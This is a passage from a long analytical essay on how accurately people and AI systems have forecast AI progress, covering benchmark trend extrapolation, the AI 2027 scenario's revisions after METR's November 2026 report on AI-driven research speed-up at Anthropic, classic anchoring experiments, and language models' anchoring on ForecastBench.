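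Todd's other mistake was not fully appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, rather than from 10% to 12%. Scores can't keep doubling, since they stop at 100%, but they often follow an S-shaped curve. One way to extend such a curve is to multiply the odds of success, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), by the same factor in each period.

If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, its odds roughly double. The table compares adding two percentage points every six months with multiplying the odds by the same factor each time.

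| Time after the 4% score | Adding points | Multiplying odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 8% | 15% |
| 2 years | 12% | 42% |
| 4 years | 20% | 93% |

A forecaster can therefore expect the current trend to continue and still make forecasts that are far too low. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

### One mistake counted many times

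A long list of forecasts that were all too slow is weaker evidence of bias than it appears. The same companies, using similar methods, produced nearly all of the results being forecast, so a forecaster who misjudged one cause would get many questions wrong.

The XPT superforecasters may have underestimated AI models' scores in mathematics, reading and exams partly because they underestimated how much companies would spend on training. Astral Codex Ten reports that their median estimate for the cost of training a leading model by 2024 was $35 million, while a leak in 2023 put the cost of GPT-4 at $63 million.

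How badly the superforecasters missed on the four XPT results depends on whether those results were independent. If they were, the superforecasters' probabilities imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If a single cause drove them, so that an Olympiad gold always came with the other three results, the chance would be 2.3%, or about 1 in 43, which is still a bad miss but much weaker evidence against the forecasters.

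The same point applies to counting questions. If the errors on any two of *n* questions have a correlation of *ρ*, their average is about as informative as this many independent questions:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.8 between questions, four questions are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and a hundred are worth only about 1.25. Adding more benchmarks therefore barely helps, and neither does asking more people if they all share the same mistake. Questions from different years, or about technologies with different causes of progress, would be more informative.

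### Forecasts that were too fast

According to Todd, when a company leader promised a capability in six months, people should have expected it in six to 18 months. He considers such forecasts only slightly too optimistic, which is reasonable for a six-month forecast. But if the delay grows in proportion to the forecast, a milestone promised in five years could take 15 years.

Todd's median forecast that frontier AI companies would have revenue of $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 also looks high now, though the outcome may still fall within his range.

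Predictions about jobs have gone wrong for other reasons. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would stop reading scans within about five years. In a 2026 interview, quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he gave two reasons why they hadn't. "Healthcare is elastic," he said, so hospitals do more scans when AI makes them cheaper to read. He had also based his picture of the profession on a former student who only interpreted scans and never talked to anyone. Hinton added that American regulators had by then approved about a hundred AI systems for reading scans, so his prediction was more accurate about the technology than about the job.

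A benchmark milestone arrives as soon as one system gets the required score, even if that system is expensive and hardly anyone uses it. Companies can also train their models to do well on the kind of task the benchmark tests. AI affects employment or economic growth only after many organisations adopt it, change how they work and find a use for the time it saves. Demand may rise in response, as in radiology, and tasks that AI can't do may limit the gains from those it can.

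In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Richard Hanania distinguishes the prediction that AI would improve very quickly from the prediction that it would transform the world. He thinks the first was clearly correct, which makes the lack of disruption more puzzling to him. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

"Economic effects" is too broad a category, because AI companies can sell several times more than anyone predicted without much change in the national statistics. Their revenue grew faster than the superforecasters expected, but $100 billion a year is only about a third of 1% of the American economy.

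### From next year's scores to distant dates

In the XPT, the correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. The most accurate participants didn't favour one side, so their views don't help us choose between distant dates. This doesn't show that short-range skill is useless at long range, because nobody knows which long-range forecasts are right.

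One reason may be that people with very different expectations for the century can agree about the next few years. The XPT participants most worried about AI and those least worried gave similar forecasts for three AI benchmarks in 2030. In the follow-up group, the two sides also gave almost the same chance (88% and 90%) that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow and how soon.

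Short-range results are also weak evidence of how long a trend will last. Suppose one forecaster thinks the trend in AI progress has a 2% chance of breaking each year, and another thinks 10%. The first gives it a 98% chance of surviving the next year and the second gives it 90%, but their estimates for surviving ten years are 82% and 35%. If the trend survives one year, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favor of the first forecaster by only 1.09, and if it survives five, by about 1.5.

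We should learn a little more in 2030 from an XPT question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result will favour the experts by nine to one if he says so, but will barely favour the superforecasters, by 99 to 91, if he doesn't.

### Anchoring on past trends

Forecasters may have anchored on slower past progress, which would explain much of this record. McCluskey's colleagues remembered decades of hype, and Todd gave the old trend half the weight. The typical LEAP panellist forecast that AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, close to an estimate that AI was used in 4.1% of American working hours in November 2024. If the two figures measure roughly the same thing, that panellist predicted no growth. Someone who took part in both the XPT and another contest recalled in an online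 comment that the other contest's website showed current scores next to its questions. The commenter suspected that this lowered uninformed forecasters' estimates.

But relying on past trends can be reasonable. In the XPT, a rule that extended them did at least as well as individual forecasters across all the questions. The forecasters may also have known too little about the newest models, misread the benchmark scale as Todd did, or made a reasonable bet on a slowdown that didn't happen. Each of these would make forecasts too low, and we can't tell from the scores which of them occurred.

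When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the risk of extinction as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of as a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. A commenter on the institute's announcement attributed this to anchoring on the numbers that percentages bring to mind, and another thought that examples of very rare events might explain the difference. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters. The comparison concerns the format of an answer, not the influence of past trends.

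Isolating that influence would require a comparison group. Organisers could randomly assign some forecasters to see a chart of AI progress since 2019 and others to see only the part since 2024, then ask both groups to predict next year's score. To separate anchoring from a reasonable use of the extra data, they could give everyone the full chart and vary only which growth rate people had to consider first.

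## AI 2027 and its revisions as a case of a lead forecast

The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. It gave a specific year and a detailed story to the idea that AI will soon speed up its own development. The project has since publicly revised its forecasts several times and explained why, so we can see how a lead forecast changes after both good and bad news.

### How the scenario came to carry the year 2027

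In the story, AI systems that write code become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially. AI passes human level around the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. *Introducing AI 2027*, the Astral Codex Ten post announcing the scenario, opens its summary of these events with "we think", so most readers would take the summary as a forecast.

One of the co-authors later explained online that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. He had moved to 2028 by publication, but the draft was nearly finished and changing every date would have been a lot of work. A reader, however, remembered Kokotajlo saying that his median was already 2028 at the start. Lifland's median was about 2031. The team used Kokotajlo's date because the scenario was supposed to represent his view, and the co-author thought that giving one person the final say was better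 than writing by committee. In hindsight, the co-author thought it would also have been reasonable to push for a date between the authors' medians.

The year in the title of AI 2027 was already slightly out of date on the day it appeared. The reason was practical rather than psychological, since a detailed story takes a lot of work to redate and the year in a title is even harder to change afterwards.

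The authors defend their choice by arguing that a scenario can show the most likely year (the mode) rather than the median. The co-author considered this fair as long as the year fell between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the authors were open about it. A concrete story also has to include details that are individually improbable. On AXRP, Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AI systems develop in the scenario, because any specific guess about an AI's goals is unlikely to be right.

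A critic in the same discussion replied that the public doesn't read scenarios this way. People would remember 2027, and if the year passed uneventfully, they would dismiss the authors and miss their argument. The critic would have set the story between 2028 and 2030. Someone else answered that it can be just as prudent to warn people that a serious risk may arrive sooner than they expect, even if the chance is below 50%.

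When steps can have long delays, a scenario that always takes the most likely next step will also run faster than its author's own mode, meaning the most likely total time. Suppose a story has four steps, each most likely to take three months but averaging six because delays can be long. The most likely lengths add up to 12 months. If the step lengths are independent and follow a typical skewed curve (a gamma distribution with shape 2), the most likely total is 21 months and the average is 24. Lifland's view that 2027 was close to the team's mode suggests that the authors largely avoided this problem, but a reader can't check that from the story.

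The newspapers that later confused the mode with the median included the Guardian, the Washington Post and the Independent, according to Longterm Wiki.

### The dated revisions

In December 2025 the team replaced the model behind the scenario. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had. Much of the change came from one assumption, that AI would speed up AI research less before it could automate coding completely. The authors' own views moved less than the models' output. Lifland had never fully trusted the old model, which gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder when his own was 2030.

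The later updates use two milestones, the automated coder (AC) from the AI Futures Model and the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). SAR arrives when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

| Forecast | AC, Kokotajlo's median | AC, Lifland's median | SAR, Kokotajlo's median | SAR, Lifland's median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 | – | – |
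| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | – | – | 2027 | 2027 |

In November, Kokotajlo moved his SAR median to a date at least a year earlier. Anyone who treated AC and SAR as the same milestone would conclude that he hardly changed his mind, since his AC median was already November 2027.

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues said that progress in coding had been faster than they expected. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months. They also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting that automated AI research would come soon. They argued that if nobody at these companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some people there do expect it must be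 some evidence for it. This is sound, although some of those researchers have presumably read *AI 2027*, so their predictions may partly reflect its forecast.

The August update described the change as slight, though Kokotajlo's AC median moved by more than half a year. Part of the difference may come from a change in the question. Until then, the forecasters had not agreed on whether their dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. From August on, Lifland and colleagues forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible.

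### Grading reality against the story

The authors also compare the pace of real events with the scenario's. At 75% of the scenario's pace, something it places 21 months after publication should take 28 months. In April 2026 they estimated the pace at roughly 65%, which implied an automated coder in 2028. In August they estimated it at 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. A pace of 75% implied an automated coder in mid-2027.

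The 65% figure hides large differences between measures. The blog Second Thoughts objected that it came mostly from benchmark scores, data centre construction and other things only indirectly related to what AI can do in practice. On the measure closest to the scenario's central claim, how much AI speeds up research, the authors' own estimate was 17% of what they had predicted. One of the authors replied that AI companies' revenue, which had been at 80% of the prediction, had since overtaken it.

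The August grading included some clear misses. AI 2027 has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects in mid-2026, and the authors saw no sign of that. They had also expected the public to pay more attention to AI than one survey showed, and they called this their biggest error. They dropped some older predictions from the calculation. The speed-up of research was still the measure furthest behind, partly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping research when the story began.

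Kokotajlo then moved the model's date for the automated coder one month earlier because of the 75% figure from the grading. This small shift is the scenario's only directly measurable effect on his later forecasts. It isn't obviously a mistake, because a scenario that has been roughly right for 16 months is evidence about what comes next.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The measure that was furthest behind in August changed the most in November. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's researchers worked at Anthropic, studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They analysed unreleased models' scores, computing power, staff numbers and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

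METR published its conclusions on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. The score had been rising by about 15 points a year and now rises by about 29, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. That is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

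The interval does not account for uncertainty about the choice of method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR suggests that this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Infobae reports that the tests also favour tasks with answers that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration.

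METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up. It guessed that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, but thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's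 conclusions, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

Critics quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) question METR's independence because it had an incentive to stay on good terms with Anthropic, which controls its access. But METR's findings were not flattering to Anthropic. In its companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It also said the company's public risk report understated the acceleration.

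### From "twice as fast" to a date in 2027

Five days later the AI Futures Project published a new forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate from METR's figures that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Simple arithmetic gives the same answer. If the total pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, AI alone adds 0.72, for a pace of about 1.7.

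The result is sensitive to both inputs:

| Total pace compared with before | If AI causes 50% of the extra | If AI causes 80% of the extra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 (low end for METR) | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.4 (all companies' models) | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3 (high end for METR) | 2.00 | 2.60 |

For research to progress 1.7 times as fast overall, employees' work would have to speed up by a factor of more than 1.7, because research also needs computing power for experiments. If progress were proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of computing power, the company would need almost three times as much effective labour to reach that speed with the same computers.

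*AI 2027* does not reach a speed-up of 1.7 until about five months after November 2026. On this measure, reality went from well behind the scenario to ahead of it in less than three months. Some of that shift was real progress, but much of it must be a change in what the authors knew, since nobody outside the companies had measured the speed-up this closely before.

The authors used several methods to turn the new figure into a date for the superhuman AI researcher. "Research taste" here means skill at choosing which experiments to run.

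| Method | SAR arrives |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| A toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson, assuming that better software alone can sustain runaway progress | some time in 2027 |
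| The AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of these dates fall in 2027, but the methods share data from Anthropic, and several depend on METR's estimate. If that estimate is too high, all the dates based on it will be wrong.

In the last method, the authors discard every run of their existing model that doesn't match the new observation. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November, so fewer than 400 of 10,000 runs would have reached it. In the typical surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, which almost inevitably leads to a date in early 2027. The authors also tried requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, which removed many of the fastest runs and made the forecast later.

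### Why the model had almost ruled it out

The low probability probably goes back to December 2025. The new model's forecast was later than its predecessor's mainly because it used a smaller speed-up before full automation of coding. That assumption failed when METR's report suggested that the speed-up before full automation was large.

Lifland and colleagues looked for explanations in both the model's inputs and its structure. One of their leading candidates concerns AI systems that code at close to the automated-coder level. They call the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions.

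Their August update had already named some possible causes. Halstead pointed out that the model did not include research taste as an indicator, although early results from P-Zero Research suggested that Claude Opus 5 had matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers. He also mentioned a rumour that companies had unused gains from pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, and that these could push progress in 2026 above the trend. If that happened, part of the acceleration is a one-off and will not continue into 2027.

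These explanations have different implications for the later milestones, which would come sooner if the estimate of present research taste was wrong but would barely move if pretraining gave only a temporary gain. Filtering the old model's runs can't show which explanation is right, because it only finds the best fit among the runs the model could produce. If the model leaves out the true cause, the remaining runs will reproduce the observation through some other cause, as happened with the missing hypothesis in the earlier Bayesian example.

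### Replies to the November forecast

The blogger thezvi accepted the direction of the change but put a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In a reply to the update, he worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, but he mostly criticized them for having been too slow before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that the document Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report, had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. He could not see why people needed METR to tell them what the companies had been saying.

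Other sceptics doubt the evidence. A critic of such scenarios, quoted by Mother Jones, wrote that METR's report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR and is very worried about the near future, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

Ramez Naam's data on real work at OpenAI and Google seem to contradict METR more directly. But Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, because the company has not released comparable detail. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggests how both could be right. It estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, AI's time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check (its author had expected four times) and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. Results on benchmarks like those in Anthropic's index could then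 improve very quickly while everyday work improves more slowly. A forecast for the superhuman AI researcher depends on which kind of task holds research back.

### Anchoring, updating or over-reaction

The forecasts moved away from 2027 and then returned to it, and the update's full title ends with the words "in 2027 After All". There is some support for the idea that the forecasters were anchored on that year all along. In August they admitted that they might have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first. Lifland, however, did look at the simple model's results before choosing his inputs. They also kept comparing events with the scenario, so it continued to shape how they organised the evidence.

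But a forecaster anchored on 2027 should have resisted moving away from it, and in December 2025 the team published a model that put automated coding years later. Before November, Lifland's median was never 2027, yet his dates moved in the same direction as Kokotajlo's. The Redwood author, who is outside the project, also moved towards faster progress in 2026. This doesn't rule out anchoring, because these people read and defer to one another. For example, Kokotajlo chose a slower doubling time for coding uplift in August partly because Lifland and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought it was slower.

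If the forecasters were simply updating on evidence, their revisions should not be predictable. They moved the forecast later once, then earlier three times. If each direction were equally likely, three moves the same way would happen by chance one time in four. Medians tend to drift later when nothing happens, which makes the run a bit more surprising, but it is far too short to show that the forecasters were under-reacting. The run also mixes two milestones and, from August, a different condition.

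The martingale test needs the probability of a fixed event, and the record contains even less data for it. In August Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Suppose he had given a finding like METR's a 4% chance, and it then raised his probability to 90%. To be consistent, he should have expected his probability to fall to about 48% without such a finding. The test therefore allows a large jump after a surprise. The movement test doesn't help either, because his probability started at 50%.

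The possibility that the authors over-reacted to METR's report is harder to dismiss. They call it the biggest single influence on their change of mind, they published within five days, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors. Conditioning on a speed-up of 1.7 also treats an uncertain estimate as a fact. Say a forecaster gave a 4% chance to a true speed-up of at least 1.7, and expected METR to report a figure this high 70% of the time if the true speed-up were that large and 10% of the time if it were not. By Bayes' rule, the forecaster should now give a speed-up that large a probability of only 23%.

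A forecaster who doubted the August model should move further. If they thought the model had an even chance of being wrong, and put the chance of such a speed-up at 20% if it was, their probability would rise from 12% to 49%. The justified update therefore depends on how much the authors trusted their model before it failed. Lifland and Halstead had both made their August forecasts less confident than the model's output to allow for unknown errors. The other evidence from Anthropic would raise the probability further. On these invented numbers, it is reasonable to make a sizeable revision without being nearly certain of the 1.7.

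Nobody can tell from this one case how much the year in the title mattered, because there is no comparison group of forecasters who had the same evidence but had read a scenario called *AI 2030*. The authors could make their record more informative by giving, in every update, the probability of the same milestone by the same date under the same conditions. Anthropic has promised to publish its analysis of the acceleration. If its figure is nearer 1.3, the size of the authors' next revision will show whether they give evidence for later dates as much weight as they gave METR's report.

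## Experiments on anchoring in people and language models

Psychologists can give people different starting numbers at random, which creates the kind of comparison group that the *AI 2027* case lacks. Their experiments show that anchoring is real and often large, but most of the questions they use have little in common with a forecast of AGI.

### The wheel and the estate agents

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100. They had rigged it to stop at either 10 or 65. They asked each participant whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65, which gives an anchoring index of:

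(45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 20 ÷ 55 ≈ 0.36

Because the wheel's number was arbitrary, the whole of this effect is error. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce it.

Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced the anchoring index in 1995. They asked one group of students 15 questions, including the length of the Mississippi River, without an anchor. They then used the 15th and 85th percentiles of those answers as low and high anchors for other students. The mean index was 0.49.

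The choice of anchors affects the index a good deal, so a low index can go with a large error. Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler asked people whether Gandhi died before or after the age of 9, or before or after the age of 140. The average estimates were about 50 and 67, even though neither anchor could be right. The estimates differed by 17 years, but the index is only 0.13 because the anchors are 131 years apart.

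Anchoring has held up well when other laboratories have repeated the experiments, unlike many famous findings in psychology. In 2014 the Many Labs project put four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions to more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. It found anchoring on all four, with larger effects than in the original study.

Experts anchor too. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents inspect a real house and read a thick packet of information about it. The packets differed only in the listing price. Agents who saw a price of $65,900 valued the house at about $67,800 on average, and those who saw $83,900 valued it at about $75,200. The agents' anchoring index was 0.41, compared with 0.48 for business students, and most of the agents wrongly denied that the listing price had influenced them. The study was small, and some of the influence may have been reasonable, because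 a seller's asking price is some evidence of a house's value.

### Why a number pulls

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor, move towards more plausible values and stop too soon. Someone who considers anything from 20% to 50% plausible might stop at 20% when coming up from 10, and at 50% when coming down from 65. If this is right, people should do better when they try harder or choose their own starting number. Paying people for accuracy didn't help in the wheel experiment. But Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich later found that it helps when people come up with the starting number themselves, as when they work out the year of George Washington's election from the date of American independence.

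Strack and Mussweiler proposed selective accessibility as the explanation for anchoring instead. To decide whether a milestone will arrive before 2030, a person imagines that it will and looks for facts that fit. Those facts are still in mind when they make their own estimate. In one of Mussweiler and Strack's experiments, people who had compared the average price of a car with a high figure were then quicker to recognise the names of expensive makes. If so, trying harder may only produce more evidence that fits the anchor, and the remedy is to think of reasons the anchor could be wrong.

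A third explanation is that the anchor distorts how people use the scale they answer on. If so, changing the units should weaken the anchor's effect, and a forecaster who has just heard "2027" might do better to give a probability of arrival by 2035 than to name a year.

All three accounts predict that people will be less biased if they make an estimate before they see the number. Researchers can easily arrange this in a laboratory, but it is hard to do in a field where everyone already knows the prominent forecasts.

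### Anchors that carry information

Suppose a person's final estimate is a weighted average of their own view and the anchor, with weight *w* on the anchor. Estimates from people who see the high anchor will exceed those from people who see the low one by *w* times the gap between the anchors, so the anchoring index is *w*.

To show that people rely too much on an informative anchor, an experimenter needs some measure of how much reliance would be justified. A number from spinning a wheel should get a weight of 0, so an anchoring index of 0.6 would be far too high. The same index would be too low for the colleague in the earlier example, whose forecasts had half the typical error and should have gotten a weight of 0.8.

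The largest forecasting experiment on anchoring lacks such a measure. For *Fooling with facts*, Yasseri and Reher (2019) added questions to a mobile game in which players predict things like share prices, flight times and the weather. Over a month in 2018, 549 players made 13,000 predictions on 62 questions without knowing they were in an experiment.

Everyone saw one hint, and players could unlock a second, which was randomly either high or low. For example, one question asked for Tesla's share price at 1 pm the following Tuesday. The first hint gave the price at the same time a week earlier, $334.34. The second correctly gave either that day's low, $326.00, or its high, $343.55.

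On 41 of the 42 standard questions, the two groups' predictions differed clearly, and the difference on the other was borderline. The mean index was 0.61. At that rate, the typical predictions for Tesla would have been about $11 apart. This looks excessive, since a player who sees the day's high can guess that there was also a low, but the experiment has no benchmark for the right response. (The actual price was $310.86, below both anchors.)

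Moving the two hints further apart increased the difference between the groups, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Players within each group also disagreed more. Players with good records were about as susceptible to the hints as the rest.

For another 12 questions, Yasseri and Reher replaced the facts with invented predictions from the game's staff. Some players forecasting Sotheby's share price read that "Sally" expected $60.31, while others read that she expected $57.81. These hints had a consistently stronger effect than the factual ones, although players knew nothing about Sally's record. Of these experiments, this one most resembles a lead forecast, because a named person gives a specific number. But the staff predictions and the facts appeared on different questions, which may explain part of the difference in effect.

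### Estimating before seeing the market

DAGGRE was a prediction market, funded by a US intelligence research agency, in which participants edited the market's current probability for an event. In *Interval Elicitation of Forecasts in a Prediction Market Reveals Lack of Anchoring* (2014), Olson, Twardy and colleagues tested whether seeing that probability anchored participants. They randomly assigned about half of 2,551 registrants to give a lowest, highest and best estimate before seeing the market's history or editing its probability. The others used the normal interface.

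People who gave estimates before seeing the market moved closer to it once they saw it. Their first edits were then much like everyone else's. The table gives the mean Brier scores, apparently on the original scale from 0 to 2.

| Forecast | Mean Brier score | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best estimate before seeing the market | 0.74 | 0.64 to 0.84 |
| Closest edit in time from the normal group | 0.69 | 0.55 to 0.83 |
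| First edit after giving an estimate | 0.60 | 0.45 to 0.75 |
| First edit in the normal group | 0.71 | 0.60 to 0.82 |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. Olson and colleagues concluded that the market's influence was not a bias, because it did not make forecasts worse and may have made them better. This is plausible because a market price summarises what many other people know.

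The evidence for it is thin, though. Only 80 people in the estimate-first group edited the market, compared with 145 in the normal group, so the extra work seems to have put people off. Those who persisted may have been unusually keen, which would undo some of the benefit of random assignment. The intervals are also wide enough to include a useful improvement from estimating first, and the scores lean in that direction. The experiment shows that people move towards a market price when they see it, but not whether they move by the right amount.

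### Anchoring in language models

Researchers can repeat these experiments on language models, which many people now use to make forecasts. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked models factual questions with numerical answers. The high anchor was 1.5 times the true answer, and the low anchor was the true answer divided by 1.5. Jhang described the same numbers as coming from either a random-number generator or a reliable source. The mobile game did not include this comparison.

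Because the quantities varied widely in size, Jhang calculated the index from logarithms. With random anchors, it averaged about 0.95 for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and about 0.04 for the larger gpt-oss-120b. Qwen's answers after the high anchor were typically more than twice its answers after the low one, while gpt-oss-120b's differed by about 3%. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small indices. Asking for several weighted estimates instead of one reduced Qwen's index to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's to 0.20.

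The best models may still anchor. A pilot found that GPT-6.1 Sol already knew too many of the answers for a fair test, and a model that knows the answer has no reason to use the anchor. A model can't already know the answer to a forecasting question. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which confident models resisted anchors even when wrong, while models with low confidence were susceptible even when accurate. If that holds generally, anchoring should be worst on the questions where forecasters most want help.

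Other studies disagree about how far using a better model reduces anchoring. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) found that anchors mostly shifted the answers of six open models in the expected direction, but by very different amounts. Jhang reviews two earlier studies that found less anchoring in models that reason before answering, and another that found anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models even when they were told to ignore the number.

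### Forecasting with the price in view

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the main public test of AI forecasters, is also a large test of how they use an informative anchor. Its questions are about events that have not yet happened. Half of the standard questions, such as whether an inflation rate will rise, come from databases. The rest come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and for these, many of the models receive the crowd's forecast from ten days before the deadline.

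Some models copied the market prices they were given. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the market prices in its instructions. Any accurate forecaster would correlate with an accurate market, but GPT-4.5 also gave the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions.

Dominus (2026) calculates the value of copying in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post from August 2026. The benchmark now reports a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score) after an adjustment for question difficulty. A perfect forecaster gets 100, and one who always forecasts 50% gets about 50.

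| Forecaster, market questions only | Brier Index, August 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters, from 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Seeing the price greatly improved the baseline models' forecasts, but they would have done slightly better by copying it unchanged. On average, then, they anchored too little. The score for copying the price depends on the questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports a score of about 81.5 on a different set.

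Copying the market price also adds no information to it. A less accurate forecaster can still be useful if its errors differ from the crowd's. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that its AI system was less accurate than the price in heavily traded markets, but that combining the two, with about a third of the weight on the AI, was more accurate than either alone.

### The disputed claim of parity

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For Cassi AI's system, the test of equal accuracy gave a *p*-value of 0.41, which means the data provide no good evidence of a difference but don't show that the two are equal. The institute warned that its human forecasts date from 2024 and that the comparison becomes less reliable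 as they age.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, and its reply, *Not So Fast*, emphasized this problem more. It also objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone. That is only partly right, because Karger and colleagues let them see and discuss one another's forecasts from about halfway through the nine-day exercise. A more serious problem is that the humans and the latest systems have never answered the same questions, so the comparison depends on the adjustment for difficulty.

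That adjustment can mislead casual readers. The superforecasters' published index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because the scale moved as the pool of questions changed. Their forecasts had not changed, but someone comparing the two figures might think human forecasters had become worse.

Dominus tested instead whether any entry could beat the market price. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 scored significantly worse than the price, and none scored significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. Dominus says the forecasters "were handed" this price, but the calculation uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the one in the instructions. Against the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard (75%) did no better than copying it. This still supports the conclusion that most entries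 add nothing to the market, but the figure of 442 overstates how badly they used the information they were given.

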